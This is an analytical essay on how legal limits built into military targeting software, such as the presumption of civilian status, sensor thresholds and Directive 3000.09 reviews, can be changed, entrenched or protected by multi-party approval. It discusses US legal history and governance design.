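In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the Department of Defense called the presumption a "legal duty". A new section of the manual lists ways to verify a target, such as checking no-strike lists, reviewing earlier approvals and identifying the target visually.

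The revision's effect in the field is harder to establish. Schmitt notes that a 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook already instructed troops to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, as a matter of practice rather than law. Six months after the revision, *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* treated the effect on training and operations as an open question.

### The case against the presumption

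Charles Dunlap, the retired Air Force lawyer who later offered arguments in support of the boat strikes, thought the revision endangered both troops and civilians. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, imagines a young sergeant who finds a crowd milling about as she enters a town deep in hostile territory. If she starts by presuming they are all civilians, she may lower her guard and lead her unit into an ambush. She may also wonder whether she can legally point a rifle at them while she finds out who they are. Dunlap argues that troops should establish the facts before assigning anyone a status.

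The example shows how a soldier could misunderstand the rule, but the presumption restricts only whom she may attack, so she can stay alert. The 2016 text did not let her fire on a crowd because of a hunch either. Dunlap's concern for civilians, which repeats the department's 2015 argument, is harder to dismiss because an enemy who knows the rule can exploit it. But that is true of any rule that protects civilians, and this one lets a commander attack despite some doubt.

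Dunlap also quotes Ted Richard, an Air Force colonel who had defended the old text in 2022. Richard thought a presumption would either add nothing or confuse people. Reinterpretation can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and he feared that future lawyers would give "doubt" and "presume" their familiar courtroom meanings and demand ever more certainty before an attack.

In the Articles of War series, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticized the manual's wording. The protocol's rule applies only in case of doubt, but the manual presumes civilian status in every case, so the department adopted a broader rule than the treaty's members had accepted. They also asked whether a higher authority could rebut the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. That question has practical importance for targeting software, because an operator may receive a list of people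 whom someone at headquarters has already classified as fighters.

Schmitt welcomed the revision. He acknowledged that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious, but hoped that training and rules of engagement would reduce the risk. In his view, no single level of certainty separates lawful attacks from unlawful ones, and an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. The attacker weighs the target's value against the harm of a mistake, after discounting that value for doubt about whether the target is what it seems, whether the attack will destroy it, and whether destroying it will bring the expected benefit.

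This approach is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold in software. A threshold of 0.9 requires the same certainty about a lookout as about a crew preparing to launch a missile. A variable threshold would fit Schmitt's account better, but someone would have to assign each target a value, and an inflated value would allow an attack despite a great deal of doubt.

### Why the effect may be small

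Voss argues that a commander seems to need the same evidence under both texts. The 2016 text set no presumption about a person's status, and the commander needed information that the person was a lawful target. Since 2023 the commander must presume the person is a civilian, but needs the same information to overcome that presumption. Voss accepts that the new starting point may have a psychological effect, but thinks nobody can set the acceptable level of doubt before an operation. She also notes the concern that some commanders will exploit this vagueness, knowing that courts cannot really enforce "good faith".

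Suppose a system marks each person "unknown" until it has evidence, and an update changes this default to "civilian". If the system proposes strikes only on people who score above 0.9, and the update doesn't change the scoring or the threshold, the proposed targets stay the same. The new default could still raise the estimate of civilian casualties if the system previously left "unknown" people out of the civilian count.

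Some passages that the department did not change may matter more. The manual counts acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to sustain combat as direct participation in hostilities. Jacobs and Durbin called this reading a "global outlier", and Voss warns that it could cover workers at an oil refinery. OLC later made a similar argument about the crews of alleged drug boats. The manual still requires "feasible precautions", although the two legislators wanted "all feasible precautions".

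When the manual is corrected, someone also has to find the documents that rely on the old text and check whether they need correcting. Voss cites a deskbook from the Army's legal school that denies any legal presumption for objects and refers to the manual's former paragraph. Ney (2020), then general counsel, sent department officials a short overview of the law of war that also drew on the December 2016 edition.

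### The same text in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense does not appear to have revised the manual or changed its formal status in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 its general counsel's website still referred readers to the manual and to the 2020 directive on the law of war programme.

The arrangements for applying the manual have changed much more. Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions that Hegseth had ended mandatory law-of-war training. He added that most of the general counsel's career deputies had left, including in the international affairs division, and that political appointees had replaced at least some of them. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Hegseth had also abolished "civilian environment teams" and other measures to limit harm to civilians. Both are critics of Hegseth, but they describe specific decisions.

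Outside scrutiny has also shrunk. Military Times (2026) reported that Hegseth had disbanded an independent panel that reviewed military justice and reported to Congress. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, September 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a civilian protection group it had co-founded.

Commanders thus work under the 2023 wording with less training and fewer specialists to help them apply it.

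### Who can reverse a correction

Because the Manual was public, journalists and scholars could quote a disputed sentence, compare it with the treaties and propose a better one without needing a leak or a security clearance. Legislators could then take up their arguments, and defenders of the old text could answer in public, as Richard did.

Publishing a rule does not oblige a department to explain why it later changes the rule. Dunlap complained that the department had not addressed Richard's analysis, and Nasu and Watts could not tell from the revision why the department had changed its view of customary law. A later Articles of War essay summarizes an argument by the law professor Adil Haque that may explain the change. He argues that the duty may not have been customary in the past, but that states now widely accept it.

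The general counsel's office tightened the text, and a future general counsel could loosen it by restoring the 2016 wording through the same working group and reusing the reasons the department published in 2015. Critics would see the change and could object at once, but last time they needed eight years to get that wording removed, and US forces would apply the looser rule in the meantime.

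## Choosing which encoded rules may be changed

Officials who can correct an encoded legal rule can also loosen it, just as they can loosen the Law of War Manual by the procedure they used to tighten it in 2023. If nobody can change the rule, a government that wants to loosen it has to find another way, but nobody can fix a mistake in the rule or update it to match new law. A designer therefore has to weigh capture, in which the people who may change a rule serve the party it should restrain, against entrenchment, in which a rule is hard or impossible to change even when it is wrong.

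### The case for fixing a rule and the case against

Constitutional theorists often illustrate this problem with the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. According to *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), many writers see constitutions as a similar way for a political community to bind itself against "its own predictable tendency to make unwise decisions". The interrogation memos suggest that governments frightened by an attack have this tendency.

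The book includes Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law once they had made it. Spinoza took this from chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, which is also a good argument against the practice. In that chapter, officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to outlaw prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days. Darius regrets the law when he learns that it condemns Daniel, but he has to send him to the lions because the law is entrenched, even though the officials manipulated him into making it.

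Software could have the same effect. If engineers had permanently built the August 2002 definition of severe pain into an interrogation system, Levin's 2004 replacement memo would not have changed what the system allowed. *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2009) asks whether legislators who write constitutions bind themselves or others. An administration that permanently encodes a permissive reading binds its successors without giving up anything itself.

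There is also a democratic objection. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive today. Dixon, in *Constitutional amendment rules*, reports that most commentators think amendment procedures exist to let people correct earlier choices in light of new information and experience. But Landau and Dixon (2015), in *Constraining Constitutional Change*, describe would-be autocrats who use the same procedures to extend their own terms or weaken the courts, and they note that such changes are often hard to reverse.

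*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that legislatures should be free to entrench ordinary laws. Posner and Vermeule, law professors who later defended the 2002 torture memo, thought this would make a government's promises more credible and its conduct more predictable. In their example, a law bans bicycles from the park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. The two-thirds requirement must also cover its own repeal, or a simple majority could repeal it first and then the ban. Software has the same weakness if an administrator who isn't allowed to edit a threshold can edit the list of people who are.

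Under American constitutional law, one legislature cannot bind the next, contrary to what Posner and Vermeule propose. Congress can therefore set a limit on military AI that the executive cannot change, although a later Congress could change it.

Even a binding rule has no effect unless people obey it. *Parchment and Politics* asks what could restrain a popular president who wants to do something the constitution forbids, as ropes restrained Ulysses. Software may provide such a restraint, because a program cannot perform a function it lacks, although a government that owns the program can usually order a different one.

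### Options between the extremes

In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau recommend making most constitutional provisions fairly easy to amend and protecting a few more strongly. A military system built this way would have a fixed core, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and adjustable settings around it. Officials could not remove a basic rule through a routine update, and engineers could make small repairs without reopening the core.

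This design fails if the adjustable settings define the words in the core. Posner and Vermeule point out that a legislature could keep the bicycle ban but declare that two-wheeled vehicles made after 1900 are "shmicycles", or order the park police to ignore cyclists. In the boat strikes, the administration kept the rule about enemy fighters but expanded who counted as an enemy. The definition of a civilian and the list of enemy groups therefore need much the same protection as the core ban that relies on them.

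Officials can also escape a limit in one product by replacing the whole system, so the limit has to apply to every system of that kind. *Constraining Constitutional Change* describes a similar tactic among would-be autocrats, who often combine amendments with a new constitution. A supplier's update can unintentionally have an effect similar to replacing the system. Wei and Shu warn that even a beneficial update may change what a model recommends or refuses, and they want the state to control when versions change.

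An asymmetric rule makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen. One official could raise a required level of certainty right after an accident, but lowering it again would take wider approval. This makes sense because wartime pressure has mostly favoured loosening. But overcautious mistakes would be easy to make and slow to undo. Operators who find a system useless may switch to a tool with fewer limits, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

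A waiting period before a change takes effect gives officials time to reconsider and critics time to object. It does little to prevent capture if the change is secret, because nobody outside the responsible office can object to it. Delaying every change would also keep known errors in use longer, so a waiting period makes more sense for changes that loosen the rules than for changes that tighten them.

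An expiry date forces officials to justify a rule again if they want to keep it. Posner and Vermeule describe the ordinary arrangement, in which laws last until someone repeals them, as a compromise between stability and flexibility, with expiry dates for subjects that need more flexibility. They also quote James Madison's objection that "the most violent struggles" would break out as laws approached their end. If an encoded restriction expires because officials did nothing, the system becomes looser, whereas an expired permission returns it to the stricter setting. Expiry therefore works better for permissions, though officials may renew them out of habit, and a permission that lapses during a battle could endanger troops.

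Congress can also reserve for itself the power to change a rule. In 2005 it banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody and said that only a later law that "specifically repeals, modifies, or supersedes" the ban could displace it (U.S. Code, *Detainee Treatment*, 2017). That wording makes it harder for a government lawyer to argue that a general authorization to use force implicitly repealed the ban, but the lawyer can still read "cruel" narrowly. Legislation is also far too slow for changing sensor settings, and Congress may leave an outdated rule in place simply because it is busy.

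Some rules become hard to change even though nobody decided they should be. Levinson and Sachs show in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politicians entrench policies by many means other than formal rules. In a military system, the cost of retraining and retesting a model could also entrench a mistake. Before calling a rule adjustable, a designer should find out how long it would take to change.

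### When people disagree about what is tighter

An asymmetric rule depends on everyone knowing which direction is tighter, and in this invented example they do not. Interceptors protect a town, and in one month 40 attack drones and 200 civilian aircraft fly toward it. The system fires at any aircraft whose hostility score exceeds a threshold, and every shot hits.

| | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold of 0.95 |
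|---|---|---|
| Attack drones shot down (of 40) | 38 | 30 |
| Attack drones that reach the town | 2 | 10 |
| Civilian aircraft shot down (of 200) | 2 | 0 |

The higher threshold looks tighter because it means fewer attacks, so under an asymmetric rule one officer could adopt it at once. It saves the people aboard two civilian aircraft but lets eight more drones reach the town, whose residents are also civilians. If the change proves to be a mistake, returning to 0.80 takes much longer because it counts as loosening.

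A better test considers each protected group separately. Write rᵢ for the expected harm to group i under the old setting and sᵢ for the expected harm under the new one. A change counts as tightening only if

sᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every group, and sᵢ < rᵢ for at least one.

Raising the threshold fails this test because it leaves the townspeople worse off. The change may still be right, but it has to go through the slower procedure.

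The hard part is deciding which groups count. If soldiers count, few limits on targeting will qualify as tightening, since almost any limit may let some enemy fighters escape. Dunlap objected to the presumption of civilian status partly for that reason. If soldiers do not count, one cautious official can increase their risk without consulting their commander. A workable compromise is to leave soldiers out of the test but let commanders return to the last approved setting within, say, two weeks of a quick tightening. After that, the ordinary procedure for loosening would apply.

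Officials may also put several changes into one revision. In 2006 the Army issued a new interrogation manual that listed 19 permitted techniques, three of them new, and prohibited others, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a letter described in Army Times' *Army interrogation manual still leaves opening for torture, advocates warn* (2021), human rights groups said the manual also dropped some of the 1992 version's prohibitions. Nobody could sensibly call the whole revision tighter or looser, so under an asymmetric rule officials would have to submit each part separately.

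### A working hybrid: the Army Field Manual statute

Congress combined several of these options when it made the interrogation manual a legal limit. Its 2005 legislation limited the military to the manual's methods, and Obama's 2009 order extended that limit to the CIA. Section 1045 of the 2016 defence authorization act, signed on 25 November 2015, put the wider limit into statute. The Senate had approved it as an amendment by 78 votes to 21, according to the Center for Victims of Torture's *McCain-Feinstein Anti-Torture Amendment* (2015). The section was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Limitation on interrogation techniques*.

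Under section 1045, interrogators may use only techniques "authorized by and listed in" Army Field Manual 2-22.3 or "any similar successor". The FBI and other federal law enforcement bodies are exempt. The Secretary of Defense may revise the manual under these conditions:

- The manual must remain public, and the Secretary must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.
- The Secretary must complete a thorough review "not sooner than three years after" the law's enactment, and once every three years after that.
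- The review must ensure that the manual complies with US legal obligations and that its practices "do not involve the use or threat of force".

A statute fixes the rule that only listed techniques are lawful, but the list itself can be changed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wrote the section with Senator John McCain, explained in the Congressional Record (2015) that undoing the limit would take an act of Congress, while any administration could revise the manual "at any time".

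The fixed half has a clear advantage over the torture statute because anyone can check whether a method is on a public list without first deciding how much pain is severe. The fixed half also limits what a president can do alone. A draft executive order of 2017 would have revoked Obama's order, but The Cipher Brief explained that this would not have freed the CIA to use other techniques. The draft was instead a step toward asking Congress to change the law. It would also have ordered a review that might have led to a looser manual, according to *The Ethics of Interrogation and the Rule of Law*.

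The law professor Robert Chesney considered the adjustable half the weak point. He wrote in *Annals of the Trump Administration #1* (2016) that the statute would no longer prohibit the CIA's old methods if the Pentagon added them to the manual. The ban on force ought to prevent that, but in *Annals of the Trump Administration #5* (2016) he doubted that "force" necessarily covers waterboarding. His worry is reasonable, given how OLC interpreted "severe" and "prolonged". The ban on force also appears only in the clause on periodic reviews, so a lawyer might argue that it does not apply to revisions made at other times.

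The duty to publish is more precise. It covers "any revisions", and Chesney thought it ruled out a classified annex. Such an annex was a realistic possibility, because the Pentagon had considered keeping the three new techniques secret in 2006 but decided against it. But the statute gives nobody the power to block a revision during the 30 days. Congress would have to pass a new law in that time or reverse the revision later. The notice period therefore protects well against secrecy but much less well against a Secretary willing to face criticism.

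The review clause shows how easily drafters can fail to set a deadline. The Senate's version required the first review within a year. Negotiators from the two chambers wanted to allow more time and wrote "not sooner than three years", which sets an earliest date but no latest one. McCain told the Senate that the Secretary had to finish on or shortly after the three-year mark, and the Center for Victims of Torture told its readers that the review was due "within 3 years". When the Department of Defense announced the first review, it repeated "no sooner than" and gave no completion date. In May 2021, five and a half years after the law passed, human rights groups were still asking for changes to the 2006 text. A review clause should state a latest date and what happens if officials miss it.

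The slow reviews also preserve errors. Just Security's *The Méndez Principles* reports that some approaches in the manual conflict with current research on interrogation and that the manual omits several effective methods. A June 2015 draft of the amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2015), would have required "evidence-based" practices, but Congress dropped this. The manual's disputed Appendix M lets interrogators separate a prisoner from others for renewable periods of 30 days, or use blindfolds and similar devices for renewable periods of 12 hours. Just Security reports that a UN committee urged the United States to reconsider whether this complies with the torture convention.

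Officials could also reclassify a harsh practice so that the rule no longer covers it. Lawfare's *Draft EO on Interrogation* warns that a clever lawyer might call sleep deprivation or extreme cold a condition of confinement rather than an interrogation technique. Army Times cites a 2006 legal memo that had already distinguished between the two. Section 1045 partly addresses this by also covering "any treatment related to interrogation", but the lawyer could deny that the cold cell was related to the questioning. Similarly, a strict rule in targeting software does little if the list of targets comes from another program that the rule doesn't cover.

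### Sorting four rules

ConstitutionNet's *Variation of amendment procedures within one constitution* says that nobody can decide in the abstract which provisions need extra protection, because the answer depends partly on past experience. In the US cases, lawyers focused mostly on definitions and factual premises, such as the meanings of "severe" and "imminent" and the existence of an armed conflict. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design* suggests entrenching the core on which people have less room for reasonable disagreement. These considerations support the following arrangement, though other designers could defend a different one.

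| Encoded rule | How it may change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking civilians | Fixed | Nobody has a lawful reason to switch it off |
| Presumption of civilian status in doubt | Slowly, in both directions | Lawyers still dispute its scope |
| List of protected sites | Quick to add, slow to remove | A new hospital needs protection at once |
| Sensor threshold | Quickly, within a fixed error limit | New equipment changes what the number means |

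The ban on attacking civilians needs its legal exception for those who take a direct part in hostilities, but the definition of "direct part in hostilities" should change only slowly. Otherwise an official could reclassify refinery workers as fighters without changing the ban itself.

The presumption should remain changeable, because a system built in 2016 with a fixed rule would have permanently encoded the department's view that no presumption existed. Tightening the presumption should also be slow, because the effect on civilians is disputed.

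A list of protected sites suits the asymmetric rule better, but the list can still be wrong. An officer may add a building that the enemy uses as a headquarters, or a field hospital may move. When a hospital moves, the operator should add the new location immediately and keep the old one until someone confirms that no patients remain there. A hospital can also lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, and commanders may then need to suspend its listing rather than delete it.

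For the sensor threshold, lawyers should set the acceptable error rate, meaning the share of civilians wrongly flagged, and let engineers adjust the threshold to meet it. In the invented district described earlier, the strict threshold of 0.9 flagged 10 of 950 civilians, or about 1.1%. Suppose a replacement camera produces poorer images, and the same threshold now flags 30 civilians, or about 3.2%. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 would loosen the rule, while raising it to 0.94 might bring the error rate back to 1.1%. If a better camera later achieves the same error rate at 0.85, engineers could lower the threshold to that level without loosening the rule. They would have to test each setting on people and conditions like those in the area of use, and moving the system to a different area would need new approval even if the threshold stayed the same.

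## Choosing who must approve a change

Suppose an official wants to lower the threshold in the invented district from 0.9 to 0.7. The share of civilians wrongly flagged would rise from about 1.1% to 6.3% (60 of 950), so engineers could not treat the request as a routine sensor adjustment, and other people would have to agree to it. Who can replace these signers matters more than how many there are, because five signers who answer to one superior may be no more of a check than one.

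Engineers already have a procedure for such requests. In configuration control, they alter an approved version only through recorded requests, assessment and approval.

### The threshold request, step by step

The main US military reference is the Department of Defense's handbook MIL-HDBK-61B, *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020). The department describes the latest edition, 61B(1), as guidance that cannot be cited as a requirement. A program office therefore has to make the handbook's steps compulsory through its contracts or its own rules. AFACPO's *Change Control*, one such written procedure, draws on the handbook, the industry standard EIA-649C and the federal security guide NIST SP 800-128.

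The process starts from an approved baseline, the version that everyone accepts as current. *Change Control* lists three kinds. The functional baseline describes what the system must do, the allocated baseline specifies which component does each part, and the product baseline describes the version actually built. The figure 0.9 belongs in the product baseline, and the limit of 1.1% on civilians wrongly flagged belongs in the functional baseline. If the office recorded only the 0.9, a reviewer could not tell that 0.7 breaches the limit. The baseline should also include the model version, the district, the definition of a fighter and the legal opinion behind the limit.

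**Request.** The official writes down the proposed change and the reason for it, in this case that the software misses 20 of 50 fighters. Somebody then has to classify the change as major or minor. Engineers usually send major changes to the customer and let the contractor handle minor ones. The superseded 2001 edition of the handbook, the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, has separate headings for change classification, the control board and "effectivity", the point from which a change applies. A threshold edit takes a few seconds and replaces no part, so it could easily pass as minor, but the classification of a change to encoded legal rules should depend on who might be harmed.

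To assess the change, engineers run both settings on the same records. They report that the new setting raises the number of people flagged from 40 to 100, adding five civilians for each additional fighter. A lawyer then asks what happens to people who are flagged, and states which reading of the law supports the change and whether that reading is new. If the only authority is an e-mail from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the lawyer attaches it.

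The program manager customarily chairs the control board, listens to its members and decides alone. That works for cost and schedule. But a program manager's career depends on satisfying the system's users, who in this case want more leads, so a change to a legal limit needs approvers who can refuse it. They might approve a threshold of 0.7 for 90 days, in this district only, and only to decide where to point a drone camera next. They might also require six minutes of review for each flagged person, which would take analysts ten hours instead of four.

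Engineers install the new setting on an isolated copy of the system and test it on records nobody used in the assessment. If the copy flags 90 civilians instead of the predicted 60, the request goes back to the board.

**Release.** The approvers digitally sign one file containing the threshold, the model version, the district and the expiry date. Fielded systems reject any file that lacks a valid signature or has changed since signing. This provides no protection if an administrator can still change the threshold on a settings page.

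The office keeps the old release and practises reinstalling it. Wei and Shu count rollback among the powers a state should keep for itself, along with "pinning", which means staying on a chosen version until the user decides to change it. Restoring the 0.9 setting would not delete the names that the looser setting had added to other lists. Somebody would have to trace and recheck those names, much as officials in 2004 had to recheck the techniques that relied on a withdrawn memo.

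These steps take time, and the delay will be more noticeable as coding gets faster. When a developer can write a change in an hour, a two-week approval looks like the main obstacle. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development, "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

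International law already requires one kind of approval. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, member states must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article lets them decide who does the review and does not mention modifications. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed the legality of its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

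US policy on weapons with autonomous functions goes further than the treaty's wording. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a legal review of any intended modification as well as of a new purchase. Such a review mostly establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully. A lawyer could approve the same system at a setting of either 0.9 or 0.7, since both are lawful with enough checking afterwards. The approval limits later changes only if the lawyer writes down the checks it depends on.

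The directive also requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The general counsel coordinates the legal review but is not one of the approvers. A working group with members from the legal, testing and AI offices advises them.

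The largest exempt category is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank the candidates. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, so that it falls outside the original approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". The service that owns the weapon submits it for review and can ask the working group whether a review is necessary, so in practice the service makes the first judgment about its own change. The likely results for a weapon that has already passed look like this:

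| Change to an approved weapon | New senior review | New testing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.7 | Only if someone judges the difference substantial | Yes |
| Armed pickup trucks added to a list of artillery | Probably | Yes |
| Weapon moved from open desert to a city | Probably | If monitoring identifies a need |
| Looser legal opinion adopted, software untouched | Not by itself | No |

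The last row matters most for reinterpretation. All the triggers concern the machine, its task or its surroundings. None is a change in the lawyers' view of who counts as a fighter. If officials intend to attack more kinds of people after such a change, the "intended target set" has arguably changed, but somebody has to notice and say so.

The testing rule is broader, because any change after the initial operational tests requires further testing. But its stated aim is to ensure that the change has not degraded "critical safety features", so a weapon that correctly applies a bad definition can still pass. Before a weapon enters service, the department must also demonstrate that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it means engineers can loosen the weapon's legal rules just as quickly.

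The scoring software in the invented district would probably not need the senior review, because it shows names to an analyst and the directive covers only weapon systems. If the software were part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would need the legal review and the testing but not the three approvals. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would be hard to apply to every database an analyst consults, but without something like it the directive does not cover many of the targeting judgments made today.

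Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. By August 2023 an official had said the process had started under the new text, but DefenseScoop could not learn which systems were involved (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department can waive the review for urgent military need.

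### Whether the directive changed in 2026

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, called the 2023 text the first major update since then. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to issue another update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review the directive every year from then on (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026, section 3).

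As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest the public can read. It may have issued a revision without releasing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more.

The memorandum does not settle whether a revision would loosen or tighten the rules. In it, Trump complained of "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also asked for rigorous testing. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that speed would take priority. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and civilians if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. He also asked about targeting recommendations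 from decision-support software, which the 2023 directive largely leaves out. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as relatively obscure but fiercely debated in Washington. Congress may set its own limits, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports one attempt.

The episode exposes a weakness in the senior review. Three officials must approve a weapon, but the deputy secretary alone signed the 2023 directive that gives them this power. A future deputy could act alone to remove one of them or redefine the weapons they review.

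### Requiring several signatures

A multi-party authorization rule requires more than one person or body to approve a change before it takes effect. The best-known example is the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical components. Each person must know the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. Missile crews follow the same principle, since two officers must turn their keys together.

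The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects against a rogue officer, a thief or a mistake, but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The crew only confirms that the order is authentic. A two-person rule for targeting software would likewise stop a technician who lowers a threshold because analysts want more leads, but not a defense secretary who orders both people to approve a change.

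Cryptography allows larger groups. In a threshold signature scheme, any k of n key holders can sign a file together, but fewer than k cannot. (This "threshold" is a number of people, unrelated to the 0.9.) The usual method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points a parabola. Suppose the secret key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five officials holds one other point on the curve. Any three of them could work out the curve, and therefore the key, while two would learn nothing useful. In a signature scheme, the three use their points to sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

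The weapon then checks one signature against one public key. In many schemes the finished signature does not show which three officials took part, so somebody has to record their names separately. In a simpler design, the weapon checks three ordinary signatures, which identify the signers but take slightly more computation to check.

Neither design can show that a signer had the legal power to approve a change. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues write that existing protocols can confirm that someone technically authorized an AI agent, but not whether that person validly held the authority to do so.

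### How many signers

The choice of k is a compromise between capture and delay. Suppose that each of five signers is captured with probability 0.2, meaning that they would approve a change they ought to refuse, and that each case is independent of the others. An improper change passes a 3-of-5 rule if at least three are captured:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three and four signers out of five. Suppose also that each signer has a 0.2 probability of being unavailable when a proper change comes up. All of these probabilities are invented. The last column adds a 10% chance that one superior replaces every signer with somebody compliant.

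| Rule | Improper change passes | Proper change blocked | Improper change passes, with a common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 10% |

A 2-of-5 rule is easier to capture than a single signer, because an official seeking approval can look for the two most pliable people. Requiring all five signatures nearly eliminates capture when signers decide independently, but it blocks two-thirds of proper changes, including urgent corrections. With these numbers, 3 of 5 is the sensible choice if the signers are independent.

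A common superior changes the result much more than an extra signature does. The failure rate of the 3-of-5 rule is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058, or about 15%, and adding signers cannot bring it below 10%. The three approvers under Directive 3000.09 all serve under the same Secretary. If each approver is captured with probability 0.2, all three would be captured only 0.8% of the time if they were independent, but their common superior raises the figure to almost 11%.

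Changing who the signers are works better. Suppose the superior can replace only three of the five signers, and the three required approvals must include at least one from the other two. A superior who replaces all three still needs approval from one of the other two, and at least one of them is captured 36% of the time. The overall failure rate drops from 15% to 8.4%, while the share of proper changes blocked rises only from 5.8% to 7.8%.

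Signers can also fail together without anyone being fired, because under Executive Order 14215 one permissive opinion from the president or the Attorney General could oblige several of them to accept that a change is lawful. They could still refuse to sign because the tests were poor, or because 0.7 is looser than the opinion allows. Signers should answer these questions separately on the signature form.

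### The removals of 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's post had been vacant since late 2024, with an acting officer filling in, according to the two former government lawyers writing in Just Security. Within weeks of Hegseth becoming Secretary, none of the three largest services still had its senior lawyer from a few months earlier.

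Hegseth said that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders, and told reporters that the dismissed officers were not well suited to their jobs. The principle behind this is reasonable, since voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and neither man has to keep an adviser he does not trust. A military lawyer who blocked lawful orders because he disliked the policy would exceed his role. But Hegseth did not publicly identify an order that either officer had improperly obstructed, so his reason is hard to test.

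The critics in Just Security think the firings probably conflicted with the statute that protects judge advocates' independent advice. They cite a CNN report that the Army's top lawyer, before being dismissed, had raised concerns about the legality of some of Trump's policies, but the CNN report does not establish that he was dismissed for this reason. The legal argument is also uncertain, because the statute forbids interference with advice but does not say that the adviser may keep the job. Still, an officer who saw two superiors dismissed could become more careful about objecting even without a formal order.

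Congress has tried to strengthen these officers before. After the torture memos, it prohibited interference with their advice and raised the services' top lawyers from two-star to three-star rank. A proposal in Just Security would now have Congress require that rank rather than just permit it, so that the lawyers are senior enough to be included when decisions are made. Rank would help an adviser to be heard, but it would do little to protect an officer who must approve a change and whom the Secretary can quickly dismiss.

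Replacing a signer is more dangerous to a control scheme than removing one, because a compliant successor can supply an approval that an empty post would withhold. The signing key should therefore not pass automatically to whoever holds the office. A rule might stop a new signer from approving any loosening of the legal rules, either for the first 60 days or until the remaining signers accept the new key. The second option, however, could let the remaining signers shut out a legitimate successor.

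### Who could hold the keys

No candidate combines expertise, independence and a clear constitutional position.

| Signer | What the signer would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judge advocate or commander | Knowledge of operations and the law of war | The Secretary can replace them |
| Justice Department | The controlling legal view | It may have written the looser reading |
| Inspector general | Experience in checking whether officials followed procedure | The president can remove them |
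| Congress | Independence from the president | It generally cannot approve executive acts one by one |
| Court | Judges with life tenure | Judges decide disputes, not settings |

The military has to supply at least one signer, since outsiders would struggle to judge how serious it is to miss a fighter. The Justice Department is a poorer choice than its authority suggests. If its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote the opinion behind a change, OLC would only be repeating that opinion by signing. OLC would be more useful certifying that the change matches its opinion. The State Department's treaty lawyers, who had no part in reviewing the 2002 torture memo, could add a second legal view, but they too work for the president.

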